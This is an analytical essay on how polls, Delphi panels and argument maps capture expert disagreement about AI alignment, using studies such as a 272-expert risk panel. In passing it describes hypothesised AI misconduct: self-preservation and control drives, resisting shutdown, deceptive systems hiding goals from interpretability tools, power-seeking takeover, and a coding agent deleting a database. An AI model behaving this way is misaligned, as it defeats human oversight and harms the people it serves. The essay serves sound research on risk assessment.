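# Structured methods for mapping expert disagreement about AI alignment

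## What alignment experts disagree about, and what a simple poll misses

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that their makers or users intend. People who study the problem disagree about how hard it is, which research helps with it and what will happen if nobody solves it. Most of their forecasts cannot be checked yet, so a government or funder who wants expert advice has to start from the disagreement. Several structured methods can show where experts disagree and why. Most rely on elicitation, which means getting experts to state their judgements in a fixed form, such as a probability or a rating. The simplest kind is an opinion poll.

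### The contested questions

Experts have long disagreed about whether advanced AI systems will develop dangerous goals of their own. Developers train a system by rewarding some outputs over others, and nobody can simply inspect it to see what goals result. Some researchers expect sufficiently advanced systems to acquire dangerous goals this way, particularly drives to keep themselves running and to gain control, since both help with almost any task. Others expect AI systems to remain tools. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, while 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without their own goals. The sample was limited, since only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed answered, and only 9.3% of respondents worked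 on AI safety. That small group answered very differently from the rest. When asked whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, they averaged 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 2.93.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could detect an AI system that hides its goals. Such a system might behave well whenever its makers are watching, so its visible behaviour would prove little. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, might expose the deception, but researchers don't yet know whether the system could defeat those tools too.

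The question that draws the most attention is how likely an existential catastrophe is, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Researchers often call this probability P(doom). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) revisits answers from 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

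Estimates from individual safety researchers are hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes three. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% but named no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the time spans and conditions differ, these figures can't be used to rank the three men by how worried they are. Others avoid numbers. Paul Christiano, co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

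### Four sources of disagreement

Two experts can give different answers because they use a word differently, disagree about the facts, hold different values, or have different standards of evidence. How to resolve the disagreement depends on which of these is the cause.

In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that works on building compassion for all sentient beings into AI systems, polled researchers and forum readers on contested statements about alignment. The statement "Non-human suffering is neglected by the AI safety community" divided the forum readers more than any other. In *What is the alignment community thinking*, CaML argues that some of them were not contradicting each other, because they meant different things by "neglected". People who agreed were more likely to mean that the suffering gets too little attention given the moral stakes, while people who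 disagreed tended to mean that it gets more attention than common sense would give it.

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are an example of experts who disagree because their factual expectations differ. LeCun thinks that people can manage catastrophic risks from AI as they arise, while Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the arguments that each man made on the same podcast. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether many well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of people developing countermeasures to new technologies applies when a failure allows no second chance. Evidence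 could in principle bear on all three questions.

Evidence would do less to resolve a dispute about values. CaML asked its panel of researchers whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than work on existential risks, and they split more widely on this statement than on any other. Two researchers could agree on every probability and still answer differently, because one cares most about preventing extreme suffering and the other about humanity's survival. Values probably don't explain the whole split, since judging what matters more "at the margin" also involves a factual guess about which work would achieve more.

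Standards of evidence are the easiest of the four to overlook. Another statement in the poll, which *Community polls on alignment controversies II* lists in full, was that most current evidence of misalignment "is actually models role-playing a misaligned AI". CaML used "role-playing" to mean that the model is acting out a persona cued by the experiment, or has misunderstood the task, and has no stable goal that would persist elsewhere. Two researchers can agree on what a model wrote and still disagree about whether it is evidence of misalignment.

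Koçak and colleagues roughly estimated how often each source of disagreement matters. They used several language models to extract the premises behind statements about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. They looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. Claims about what causes what made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7% and present facts 19.0%. These three categories, which are all factual expectations broadly understood, made up about 85% of the total. Values made up 11.1%.

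These shares describe guests on one podcast, not the field as a whole. People also often leave their values unstated, although the researchers had the models fill in missing premises. Their scheme has no category for standards of evidence. It also counts a divergence only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same proposition, so it may well undercount cases where they use the same word to mean different things.

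### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

A poll that asks each expert for a single probability of catastrophe can show whether the experts agree, but not whether each one is sure or guessing. Lohn (2026) proposes, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, that polls keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, that it will not.

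Lohn explains the idea with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Evidence for a star covers 1/6 of the die, evidence against covers 2/6, and ignorance covers the remaining 3/6. Write these as C, N and I, which always add up to one. Lohn then defines three quantities:

- Belief = C, the evidence in favour. For the die it is 1/6.
- Plausibility = 1 − N, whatever the evidence has not ruled out. For the die it is 4/6.
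- Probability = C / (C + N), the share of the known evidence that is favourable. For the die it is 1/3.

Applied to AI, this can change what a disagreement appears to be about. In an earlier study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a group of concerned participants put it at 0.25, a 250-fold gap. Lohn shows that both groups could nonetheless have exactly the same Belief:

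| Group | Evidence for (C) | Evidence against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

By these numbers, nobody disputes the case for catastrophe, but the groups disagree about how strong the case against it is and how much anyone knows.

The numbers are hypothetical because nobody asked those groups the two extra questions. The concerned row also requires "25%" to mean the ratio of two tiny quantities, and probably few people who say "25%" have that in mind. Lohn thinks the groups' actual Beliefs probably did differ, and notes a difference in their standards of evidence: the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. He also concedes that experts' ratings of evidence may be no more accurate than their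 probabilities.

Experts' answers are also hard to combine. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the standard formula for combining independent experts gives a joint Belief of 0.32. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will come, the same formula gives 0.042. Anyone combining the answers therefore needs to know what the experts meant by the remainder, and a poll that asks only for a probability does not collect that information.

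In Kauk's main study, newer language models agreed more closely with one another than older ones did, but expressed more uncertainty. He put the 2023 survey question to 241 models and asked each for a probability and a 90% interval around it. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points among the older models and 3.4 among the newer ones, but the upper ends of the intervals were higher in the newer models.

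### A 2026 poll as a baseline

In CaML's simple poll, 14 researchers first privately rated their agreement with 14 statements on an 11-point scale. CaML then put those statements and one more to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and collected 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement. For each statement, CaML reported the mean, from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), and the standard deviation.

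The two samples differed on whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. Of the forum voters, 84% agreed that they will. The panel's mean was +0.4, close to neutral, with a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought hiding was likely only under strong training pressure or if the AI had a lot of control over training. Another expected a cat-and-mouse contest, and a third said it would depend on specifics.

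The figures give little support for concluding that experts are less worried than amateurs. Even if the 14 panellists were a random draw from alignment researchers, the standard error of their mean would be about 0.7 points (2.6 divided by the square root of 14), so +0.4 is compatible with a mild lean either way. Panels with the same mean and standard deviation can also have very different distributions of opinion. Suppose seven members of one panel vote +3, six vote −2 and one votes −3, while in another panel five vote 0, five vote +1, two vote +5, one votes −4 and one votes −5. Both panels have a mean of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6, and in both exactly half the members agree. But the first panel is split into two camps, while most members of the second are near the middle. CaML avoided this particular problem by plotting the individual votes.

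Plotting the results does not resolve the caveats CaML itself raised. The panel was skewed: Howie Lempel, a reader, objected that about five of the 14 members seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience and at least two more focused strongly on suffering, a larger share than in the field as a whole. CaML accepted the point. CaML also had a stake in the subject, and as organiser it picked the participants, wrote the questions and prepared the summaries. The statement closest to its mission, that compassion should be among the traits alignment promotes, won 89% agreement from forum voters, but CaML did not put it to the panel.

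Voters also interpreted some words differently, including "neglected", "suffering", "consciousness" and "post-AGI" (after the arrival of artificial general intelligence). One reader wrote that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions.

Votes at the middle of the scale are also hard to interpret. CaML told voters that their percentage of agreement was their credence, so a vote at the midpoint should mean "50% likely". But some people may have chosen it because they had no idea, and others with no idea may have skipped the statement. CaML acknowledged that, except through comments, it could not distinguish these people from a well-informed voter who had considered the matter and chosen the middle. Offering a verbal middle option does not obviously help. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security*,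 48% of respondents said that whether operators could regain control of a rogue cyber AI "depends entirely on implementation", which may reflect a considered view or the lack of one.

### What structured methods add

Five methods are meant to recover some of what such a poll leaves out. In a Delphi panel, anonymous experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between, so the organiser can learn whether views change; MIT Sloan describes one with 272 experts on AI risks. An argument map diagrams the claims for and against a conclusion, sometimes with a probability on each, and helps people find the premise they disagree about. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree look together for cruxes, which are claims or future events that would change someone's view of the main question if settled. A deliberative poll surveys a sampled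 group before and after its members read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts, which shows what people think once they have considered the matter. Opinion clustering groups people by how similarly they vote on many short statements, so it can reveal camps that averages hide, such as the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" viewpoints in Field's survey.

Reports on these methods often confuse convergence with consensus. Convergence is a fall in the spread of answers over time, whatever its cause. Consensus is agreement that meets a stated rule, such as 90% of answers lying within one point of the median. If every member of the imaginary two-camp panel moved halfway towards the group's mean, the standard deviation would drop from 2.6 to 1.3, a large convergence. The panel would still lack consensus, because the camps would sit at about +1.7 and −0.8, with the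 median between them and no member within a point of it. Conversely, a panel whose members all vote +4 or +5 in the first round has consensus under this rule without any convergence.

Convergence also doesn't show why people moved. They may have learned from each other's reasons. They may have been herding, which means moving towards others' answers only because others gave them. Or they may have been anchoring, which means giving a number closer to one they had already seen. Kauk suspects something like copying in his language models, whose estimates drew closer together around 10%. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and he thinks the models plausibly reflect an average of what humans have already written.

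## Delphi panels: anonymous rounds with feedback

Between rounds of a Delphi panel, the experts usually see a summary of the group's answers and some anonymous reasons for them. Their answers tend to converge, and much of the debate about Delphi is over what that convergence means.

### From RAND to the policy Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method for military forecasting. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), who wrote the first peer-reviewed article about it, said its purpose was to obtain the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. In *Delphi*, Dalkey placed the method in the "Advice Community", the consultants and in-house advisers who supply governments and companies with information, predictions and analyses.

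Such advisers would normally meet as a committee, and the RAND researchers wanted to avoid the problems that meetings create. In a meeting, a junior researcher may hesitate to contradict the head of a laboratory, who may be reluctant to back down in front of junior staff. Anonymity keeps rank out of the exchange, because panellists don't know whose argument they are reading, and it lets them change their minds without embarrassment. This should help in alignment research, where some of the experts work for the companies whose products they are assessing. Repeating the questions lets people correct a misreading or consider something they had forgotten. Because the organiser passes on a summary, hundreds of people in different countries can exchange information without meeting.

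*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. Between rounds, the organiser works out the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, and invites anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their answer. Suppose eleven experts estimate the chance that a safety technique will fail, and answer 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 70%. The median is 10% and the interquartile range runs from 5% to 20%, so the organiser asks the people who said 2%, 3%, 40% and 70% for their reasons. If the person at 70% has seen an unpublished experiment in which the technique failed, the rest of the panel can now take it into account, and the median may rise.

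The same step can also produce convergence without learning. The four outliers might have no time to write down their reasons and simply move to the nearest edge of the range. The answers would then run from 5% to 20% instead of from 2% to 70%, with the median still at 10%. The procedure puts more pressure on outliers because people in the middle never have to justify their answers.

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that answers in RAND's experiments usually converged strongly, mainly between the first and second rounds. In his history of the method's early years, the sociologist Christian Dayé criticises its users for mistaking such convergence for consensus. A forecasting textbook, OTexts' *The Delphi method*, still explains "satisfactory consensus" as a fall in the variability of responses to a satisfactory level. This is a consensus rule only if the organiser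 states that level in advance. Otherwise, the eleven experts could reach "consensus" just because four of them gave in.

RAND also published one of the harshest early critiques, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which measured the method against the standards of the time for sampling, test design and the use of experts. Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that researchers should replace it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps as an informal aid to thinking. The method spread nonetheless. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, still describe it as a process for developing a group consensus that then serves as a form of evidence. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* gives the more modest goal of exploring whether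 a consensus exists.

In a policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, the organiser looks for the strongest opposing views on a policy question and tries to bring out the assumptions behind them, rather than seeking consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran one in mid-2024 on how Europe should govern AI. They invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, 29 different people in all. For some proposals, panellists rated likelihood and desirability separately, whereas a single rating of support would have mixed the forecast with the value judgement. They saw greater citizen participation, for example, as desirable but less probable.

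Ojanen and colleagues also changed the questions between rounds. They used the first round to find the issues that divided people most, then dropped a type of ranking question that panellists had found hard to answer. They let new people join, so only 12 of the 19 second-round panellists had taken part in the first. They passed on only general findings from the first round. These changes brought in more views and fixed some bad questions, but they meant nobody could measure whether feedback had changed anyone's mind. The panel dealt with regulation, and several members said they worried more about near- and medium-term harms to society than about existential risk, so it offers little on alignment itself.

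### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

A much larger Delphi panel did rate misalignment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries which of 24 AI risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable to them and who is responsible for addressing them. One risk was misalignment, listed as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Another was AI having dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons development or the ability to spread copies of itself. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the team says the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. Many of the panellists are also co-authors.

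The team recruited participants by emailing experts from a database they had compiled, asking participants to nominate colleagues, opening a public form where experts could nominate themselves, and approaching people through professional networks. They could track responses only for the database and the nominated colleagues, where 826 invitations led to 163 completed surveys, a rate of 20%. Up to 109 of the 272 participants therefore came through the public form and professional networks, and nobody knows how many others saw those appeals without responding. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

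To qualify, panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive research contributions. Among those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies.

Panellists then chose the risks they knew enough about to rate. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 125 for misalignment and 120 for dangerous capabilities. Letting panellists choose spares them from guessing about topics they have never studied, although their standard for expertise was evidently not very strict, since the average panellist claimed it in more than eight of the 24 risks. Self-selection probably also raises the severity ratings for misalignment, because someone who thinks the idea is confused is less likely to have specialised in it.

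To rate severity, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who was sure that a risk would cause substantial harm could put all 100 points there, while one who thought it would cause either negligible or catastrophic harm could put 50 on each. Both answers would have an average severity of 3 out of 5, but the team could tell them apart. Panellists did this for a "business as usual" scenario and again for one in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

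"Catastrophic" covered far more than existential catastrophe. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The change left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a $50 billion loss fits neither category.

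Panellists also used five-point scales to rate the vulnerability of 14 economic sectors and seven types of actor, including AI developers, users and affected members of the public, and to rate how much responsibility each type of actor bears for each risk. They could answer "Don't know", which avoids a problem in CaML's poll, where a midpoint vote could come from someone who didn't know.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October, panellists saw histograms of the first-round ratings, other people's anonymous comments and the team's summaries of those comments, prepared with help from language models. They could then revise their answers. The November round repeated the process with the October results. 214 panellists, or 79%, completed all three rounds.

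In the second and third rounds, the team pre-filled the form with each panellist's earlier answers. This must have saved a lot of work, since each risk required 28 ratings and the average panellist would otherwise have had to enter well over 200 ratings per round, plus the severity estimates. But the responses would look the same whether a panellist clicked through without thinking or weighed the other arguments and kept their answers.

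### What counted as consensus

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues set two conditions. At least 90% of ratings had to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to lie exactly on it. Two invented panels show why both conditions matter. Each has 20 members, who rate how vulnerable some actor is from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely):

| Panel | Members rating 2 | Members rating 3 | Members rating 4 | Median | Within one point of median | Exactly on median | Consensus |
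|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 3 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 70% | Yes |
| Split | 9 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 100% | 10% | No |

Both panels have a mean and median of 3, and every member's rating is within one point of the median. But in the split panel, nine people think the actor is minimally vulnerable, nine think it is highly vulnerable, and only two gave the median rating. This panel would meet the 90% condition, and only the 60% condition would exclude it.

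The paper sets the threshold for that condition at 60% in the methods section but 50% in the supplement, and the captions of the charts that mark consensus mention only the 90% condition. If the team used only the 90% condition to draw the charts, a split panel like the one above would appear as a consensus.

Other organisers define consensus differently, so the same answers can count as consensus under one rule but not another. Ojanen and colleagues counted a "high" consensus when more than 80% of panellists chose either of two neighbouring points at one end of the scale, such as 4 or 5. If nine members of a 20-person panel rated an actor 5, nine rated it 4 and two rated it 3, the panel would have a high consensus by their rule, because 90% chose 4 or 5, but none under the 60% condition, because only 45% chose the median of 4.

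In the 272-expert study, panellists agreed most often about extreme cases. Ratings of an actor's vulnerability to a risk reached consensus 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". The panel agreed, for instance, that AI users are extremely vulnerable to the concentration of power. Responsibility ratings followed a similar pattern, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, describes it for economic sectors too.

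Some of this contrast may come from the arithmetic of the rule. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, more than half of the ratings must be 5s. Such a panel automatically meets a 50% condition and comes close to meeting a 60% one, while a panel with a median of 3 might have almost no ratings of 3. The 90% condition is not met automatically, and it allows only two ratings, 4 and 5, at the top of the scale, compared with three in the middle. How far the arithmetic favours extreme ratings therefore depends on which version of the rule the team applied. The experts may well have agreed more about extreme cases, but the figures of 81% and 14% don't reliably measure how much more.

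### Disagreement about catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues did not apply a consensus rule to severity because panellists had given distributions, not single ratings. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the experts reached consensus on how dangerous misalignment is. Under business as usual, the panellists' average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and about 17% for misalignment. With pragmatic mitigations, the averages fell to 12% and 9%.

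Panellists disagreed most about the tails of these distributions. Their estimates of expected severity clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues attribute the greater disagreement to the lack of historical frequencies to start from.

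The averages hide this disagreement, but the published confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of the spread. For dangerous capabilities, the average is 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. Multiplying by the square root of the number of raters gives a standard deviation of about 27 points if all 120 answered in the final round, or 24 if only 79% did. Either figure is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below 0%, that means many low answers and a minority of very high ones. For example, if three quarters of the panel said 7% and one quarter said 65%, the average would be 21.5% and the standard deviation 25 points. A smoother spread could produce the same figures, so they don't prove that the panel split into two camps, but 21.5% is probably a poor description of a typical panellist's view.

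The written comments give some idea of why people differed over misalignment. Two panellists, for example, had different factual expectations about what kind of AI is coming. One extrapolated from benchmarks and expected that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. They thought a misaligned system with such abilities could well go undetected at first, and judged a catastrophe quite likely under business as usual. The other expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a limited goal such as maximising profit or managing a power grid. This panellist thought such systems would cause many smaller harms, and so put less weight on the extremes.

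Feedback can carry an argument from one panellist to another, as it did in a dispute over the word "goals". The summary included one expert's view that harm comes from human values built into a model, "not because AI has its own goals". Another panellist replied that this took too human a view of what a goal is. They gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while working through a checklist it had made. They argued that the agent was pursuing a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, whatever was going on inside it. Someone who accepted this might raise their estimate without changing any belief about how AI systems behave.

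Other differences in interpretation may have remained after all three rounds. The team kept its description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, partly to avoid anchoring people on numbers, and acknowledges that panellists may have imagined different policies. The panellist who extrapolated from benchmarks expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress and forcing laboratories to adopt basic internal security. Anyone who thought a slowdown too costly to count as "pragmatic" would have been assessing a different set of policies.

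The category of dangerous capabilities was also broad. One panellist argued that these capabilities had already caused severe harm, because AI-enhanced drones had added between 1,000 and 100,000 casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Others might have counted those casualties under a separate risk on the list, the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks.

The panel didn't agree on priorities either. The team asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the panel chose it, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.

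### Movement between rounds

Saeri and colleagues do not report how far answers moved between rounds, how their spread changed from September to November, or how many panellists revised a rating. The project's public chart of severity ratings, MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, shows only third-round data. The team has made its data public, so others may be able to calculate these changes.

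Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether the experts already agreed in September or came to agree after seeing each other's answers. The team considered defining consensus by how stable the answers were, which would have required measuring how much they changed, but chose fixed thresholds because it considered them easier for readers to interpret.

The comments show that some panellists changed their ratings, and a few explained why. One raised their rating of the education sector's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI agents by two points, from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable. They said they agreed with other experts' comments, and added that schools hold sensitive student records and often lack the resources to oversee such systems. Another panellist assigned developers more responsibility for unreliable AI, arguing that developers should tell the businesses using their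 models what the models can't do.

Others kept their views after seeing the majority's answers. One rejected the majority view that developers bear primary responsibility for security flaws, arguing that whoever puts a system into use has to secure it. Another thought users should bear more responsibility than developers and compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would end up making only blunt knives.

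These examples show that reasons can change minds in a Delphi panel and that panellists can still dissent. They can't be used to estimate how often either happens, because the team selected three to five excerpts for each risk, favouring comments that were clear, concrete and representative of a pattern. Even a panellist who cites an argument may also have been influenced by the histogram, since the feedback contained both. Separating the two effects would require an experiment in which some panellists see only numbers and others also see reasons.

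### Exposing disagreement without resolving it

Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" the disagreements they found. They consider the disagreement about vulnerability largely factual, so better evidence could in principle settle it. They consider the disagreement about responsibility largely a matter of values, because whether a company that rents out computing power should be held responsible for what others do with it depends on how one assigns blame along a supply chain. For the disagreement about catastrophic harm, they point to the lack of precedents.

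The panel surely did not resolve the dispute over catastrophe, since the final answers varied so widely. The published results don't show whether the rounds narrowed it. If the spread of answers was twice as wide in September, the feedback had a considerable effect, for better or worse, but if it was the same, two rounds of feedback achieved almost nothing.

The published results also show only part of the disagreement. To protect anonymity, the team published comments without linking them to individual experts. Readers can see the arguments about misalignment and the average probability, but can't tell whether the people who gave high probabilities share a premise that the others reject. The team's list of questions also didn't include one about what evidence would change a panellist's mind. MIT's public summary leads with five takeaways, including that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a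 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but none of the five mentions disagreement.

The division into factual and value disputes is probably too simple as well. One panellist objected that governments and regulators can't be vulnerable to failures of AI governance, because a regulator that fails has done its job badly but has not itself been harmed. More evidence would not settle this disagreement, because it depends on what "vulnerable" means.

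One argument for Delphi, made by Saeri and colleagues, is that repeated rounds reduce the artificial disagreement that arises when experts misunderstand a definition, leaving the real disagreement visible. This did not work for the welfare of AI systems. The severity scale had no category for harm to an AI, and some panellists rated responsibility for harm to AI systems while others rated responsibility for harm to humans. The comments revealed the confusion, and the team left these ratings out of its main charts. Its panellists revised their answers to fixed questions, whereas Ojanen and colleagues could drop questions that had gone wrong. Keeping the questions fixed lets an organiser measure how answers change between rounds, but prevents them from correcting flaws in the questions.

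For the disagreements that remain, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration. But two experts can't look for evidence that would settle a dispute until they know which premise they disagree about, and a histogram of their conclusions can't show this.

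## Argument maps: finding the premise on which people part

Two experts who give very different probabilities of catastrophe may agree about most of the steps that lead to it. Both may expect developers to build AI systems that outperform people at most tasks, and both may think such a system would be very dangerous if misaligned, but they may disagree about whether ordinary training will leave it misaligned. They could argue about the conclusion at length without discovering this. An argument map sets out each claim separately, so they can move quickly through the claims they agree on and spend their time on the one they dispute.

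In the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, Koçak and colleagues list seven points where the two men's arguments collide. They include whether developers can add safeguards step by step, whether anyone can guarantee that an AI will obey, and whether building safe AI is more like refining a jet engine or looking for a perpetual motion machine. The language models that compared the arguments traced these three points, and a fourth, to one forecast, whether superintelligence will arrive gradually. If the men settled that forecast, only two of the other six points should remain. This is probably too neat, since Yampolskiy also argues that no method of verification reaches certainty, and he could go on believing that even if progress turned out to be slow. Still, it would be easier for them to discuss the forecast and the two remaining points than all seven.

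### From a diagram to a probability model

An argument map shows claims as nodes, usually drawn as boxes, and connects them with lines called links. A support link runs from one claim to another that it makes more likely, and an attack link runs to a claim that it makes less likely. For example, the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach if one keeps running supports the claim that an advanced AI will resist shutdown, and the claim that developers can reward systems for accepting shutdown attacks it. Some premises support a conclusion only when combined. The premise that an AI would want to prevent a shutdown gives little support unless the AI would also be able to prevent it. A careful mapmaker marks such premises as joint, because refuting one of them defeats the argument, whereas refuting one of two separate supports leaves the other intact.

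This kind of diagram does not show how much each claim matters. To turn it into a Bayesian network, the mapmaker gives every node a probability for each combination of answers at the nodes that point to it. *AMTAIR*, which describes prototype software that uses language models to build such networks, starts with a textbook example. Rain falls with probability 0.2. The sprinkler runs with probability 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it doesn't. The grass gets wet with probability 0.99 if it rains and the sprinkler runs, 0.8 with rain alone, 0.9 with the sprinkler alone and 0.01 with neither.

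These seven numbers determine all the other probabilities. The overall probability that the sprinkler runs is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322, and a similar sum gives 0.453 for wet grass. The calculation also works backwards, so someone who sees wet grass should raise their probability of rain from 0.2 to about 0.35.

A policymaker could change one number in an alignment map and see how the conclusion changes. *AMTAIR* illustrates this with Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. In the software's version, the probability that developers deploy a misaligned system is 0.7. If a safety certificate cut that to between 0.1 and 0.2, the risk of catastrophe would fall from about 5% to about 1.2%. The certificate's effect is a guess, but a critic can see which number to challenge.

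### Which premise divides two experts

Suppose two experts consider a chain of three premises, and each gives a probability for every premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Expert A | Expert B | A's figure divided by B's | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build advanced AI that pursues goals | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 5.5% |
| Its goals conflict with what people want | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 84% |
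| It gains enough power to cause an existential catastrophe | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 10.5% |
| All three (product) | 0.27 | 0.032 | 8.44 | 100% |

A poll would record only the bottom row, where A's probability is more than eight times B's. The three ratios above it multiply to 8.44, so their logarithms add up to ln 8.44, and each premise's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by that sum. The second premise accounts for 84% of the gap (ln 6 / ln 8.44, or 1.79 / 2.13).

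Subtracting probabilities would be simpler, but the answer would depend on whose estimates one starts from. If B adopted A's figure for the second premise, B's total would rise from 0.032 to 0.192, closing 67% of the gap between them. If A adopted B's figure instead, A's total would fall from 0.27 to 0.045, closing 95% of it. Logarithms give 84% either way. However, they give a premise that the experts put at 0.006 and 0.001 as much weight as one they put at 0.6 and 0.1, even if both experts think the first is practically impossible.

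The second premise is therefore a crux for B, because adopting A's figure for it would raise B's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 3.2% to 19%. The third premise, that a misaligned AI could seize power, is not a crux, because adopting A's figure would raise B's estimate only to 4%. A and B would therefore gain little by debating it.

A map can also reveal disagreement that a poll would miss, between people whose conclusions match. A third expert who answers 0.16, 0.5 and 0.4 arrives at 0.032, the same result as B. But B thinks AI will probably pursue goals that suit us, while the third expert doubts that anyone will build goal-directed AI and gives even odds that its goals would suit us if they did, so the two would presumably want to fund different research.

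### Maps of the alignment debate

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses a diagram, mainly of events, to show how an AI that keeps improving itself might seize control from humanity, partly to identify the key uncertainties. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps the disagreements. Its boxes contain contested questions, and arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from them to other questions, scenarios and research approaches.

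One box holds the question of whether the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single agent with unbounded goals. People who answer yes tend to worry that any safeguard short of a near-proof will fail, because the system will find a way around it. Those who instead expect a collection of specialised AI services can rely more on correcting mistakes as they appear. Cottier and Shah thought this question was a strong crux for how much assurance alignment needs.

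The diagram comes with a warning that its arrows stand for evidence, not logical implication. It also leaves out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the idea that an AI's goals needn't become more humane as it becomes more intelligent. Leaving these out keeps the diagram readable, but an outsider who rejects one of them won't find their objection on it.

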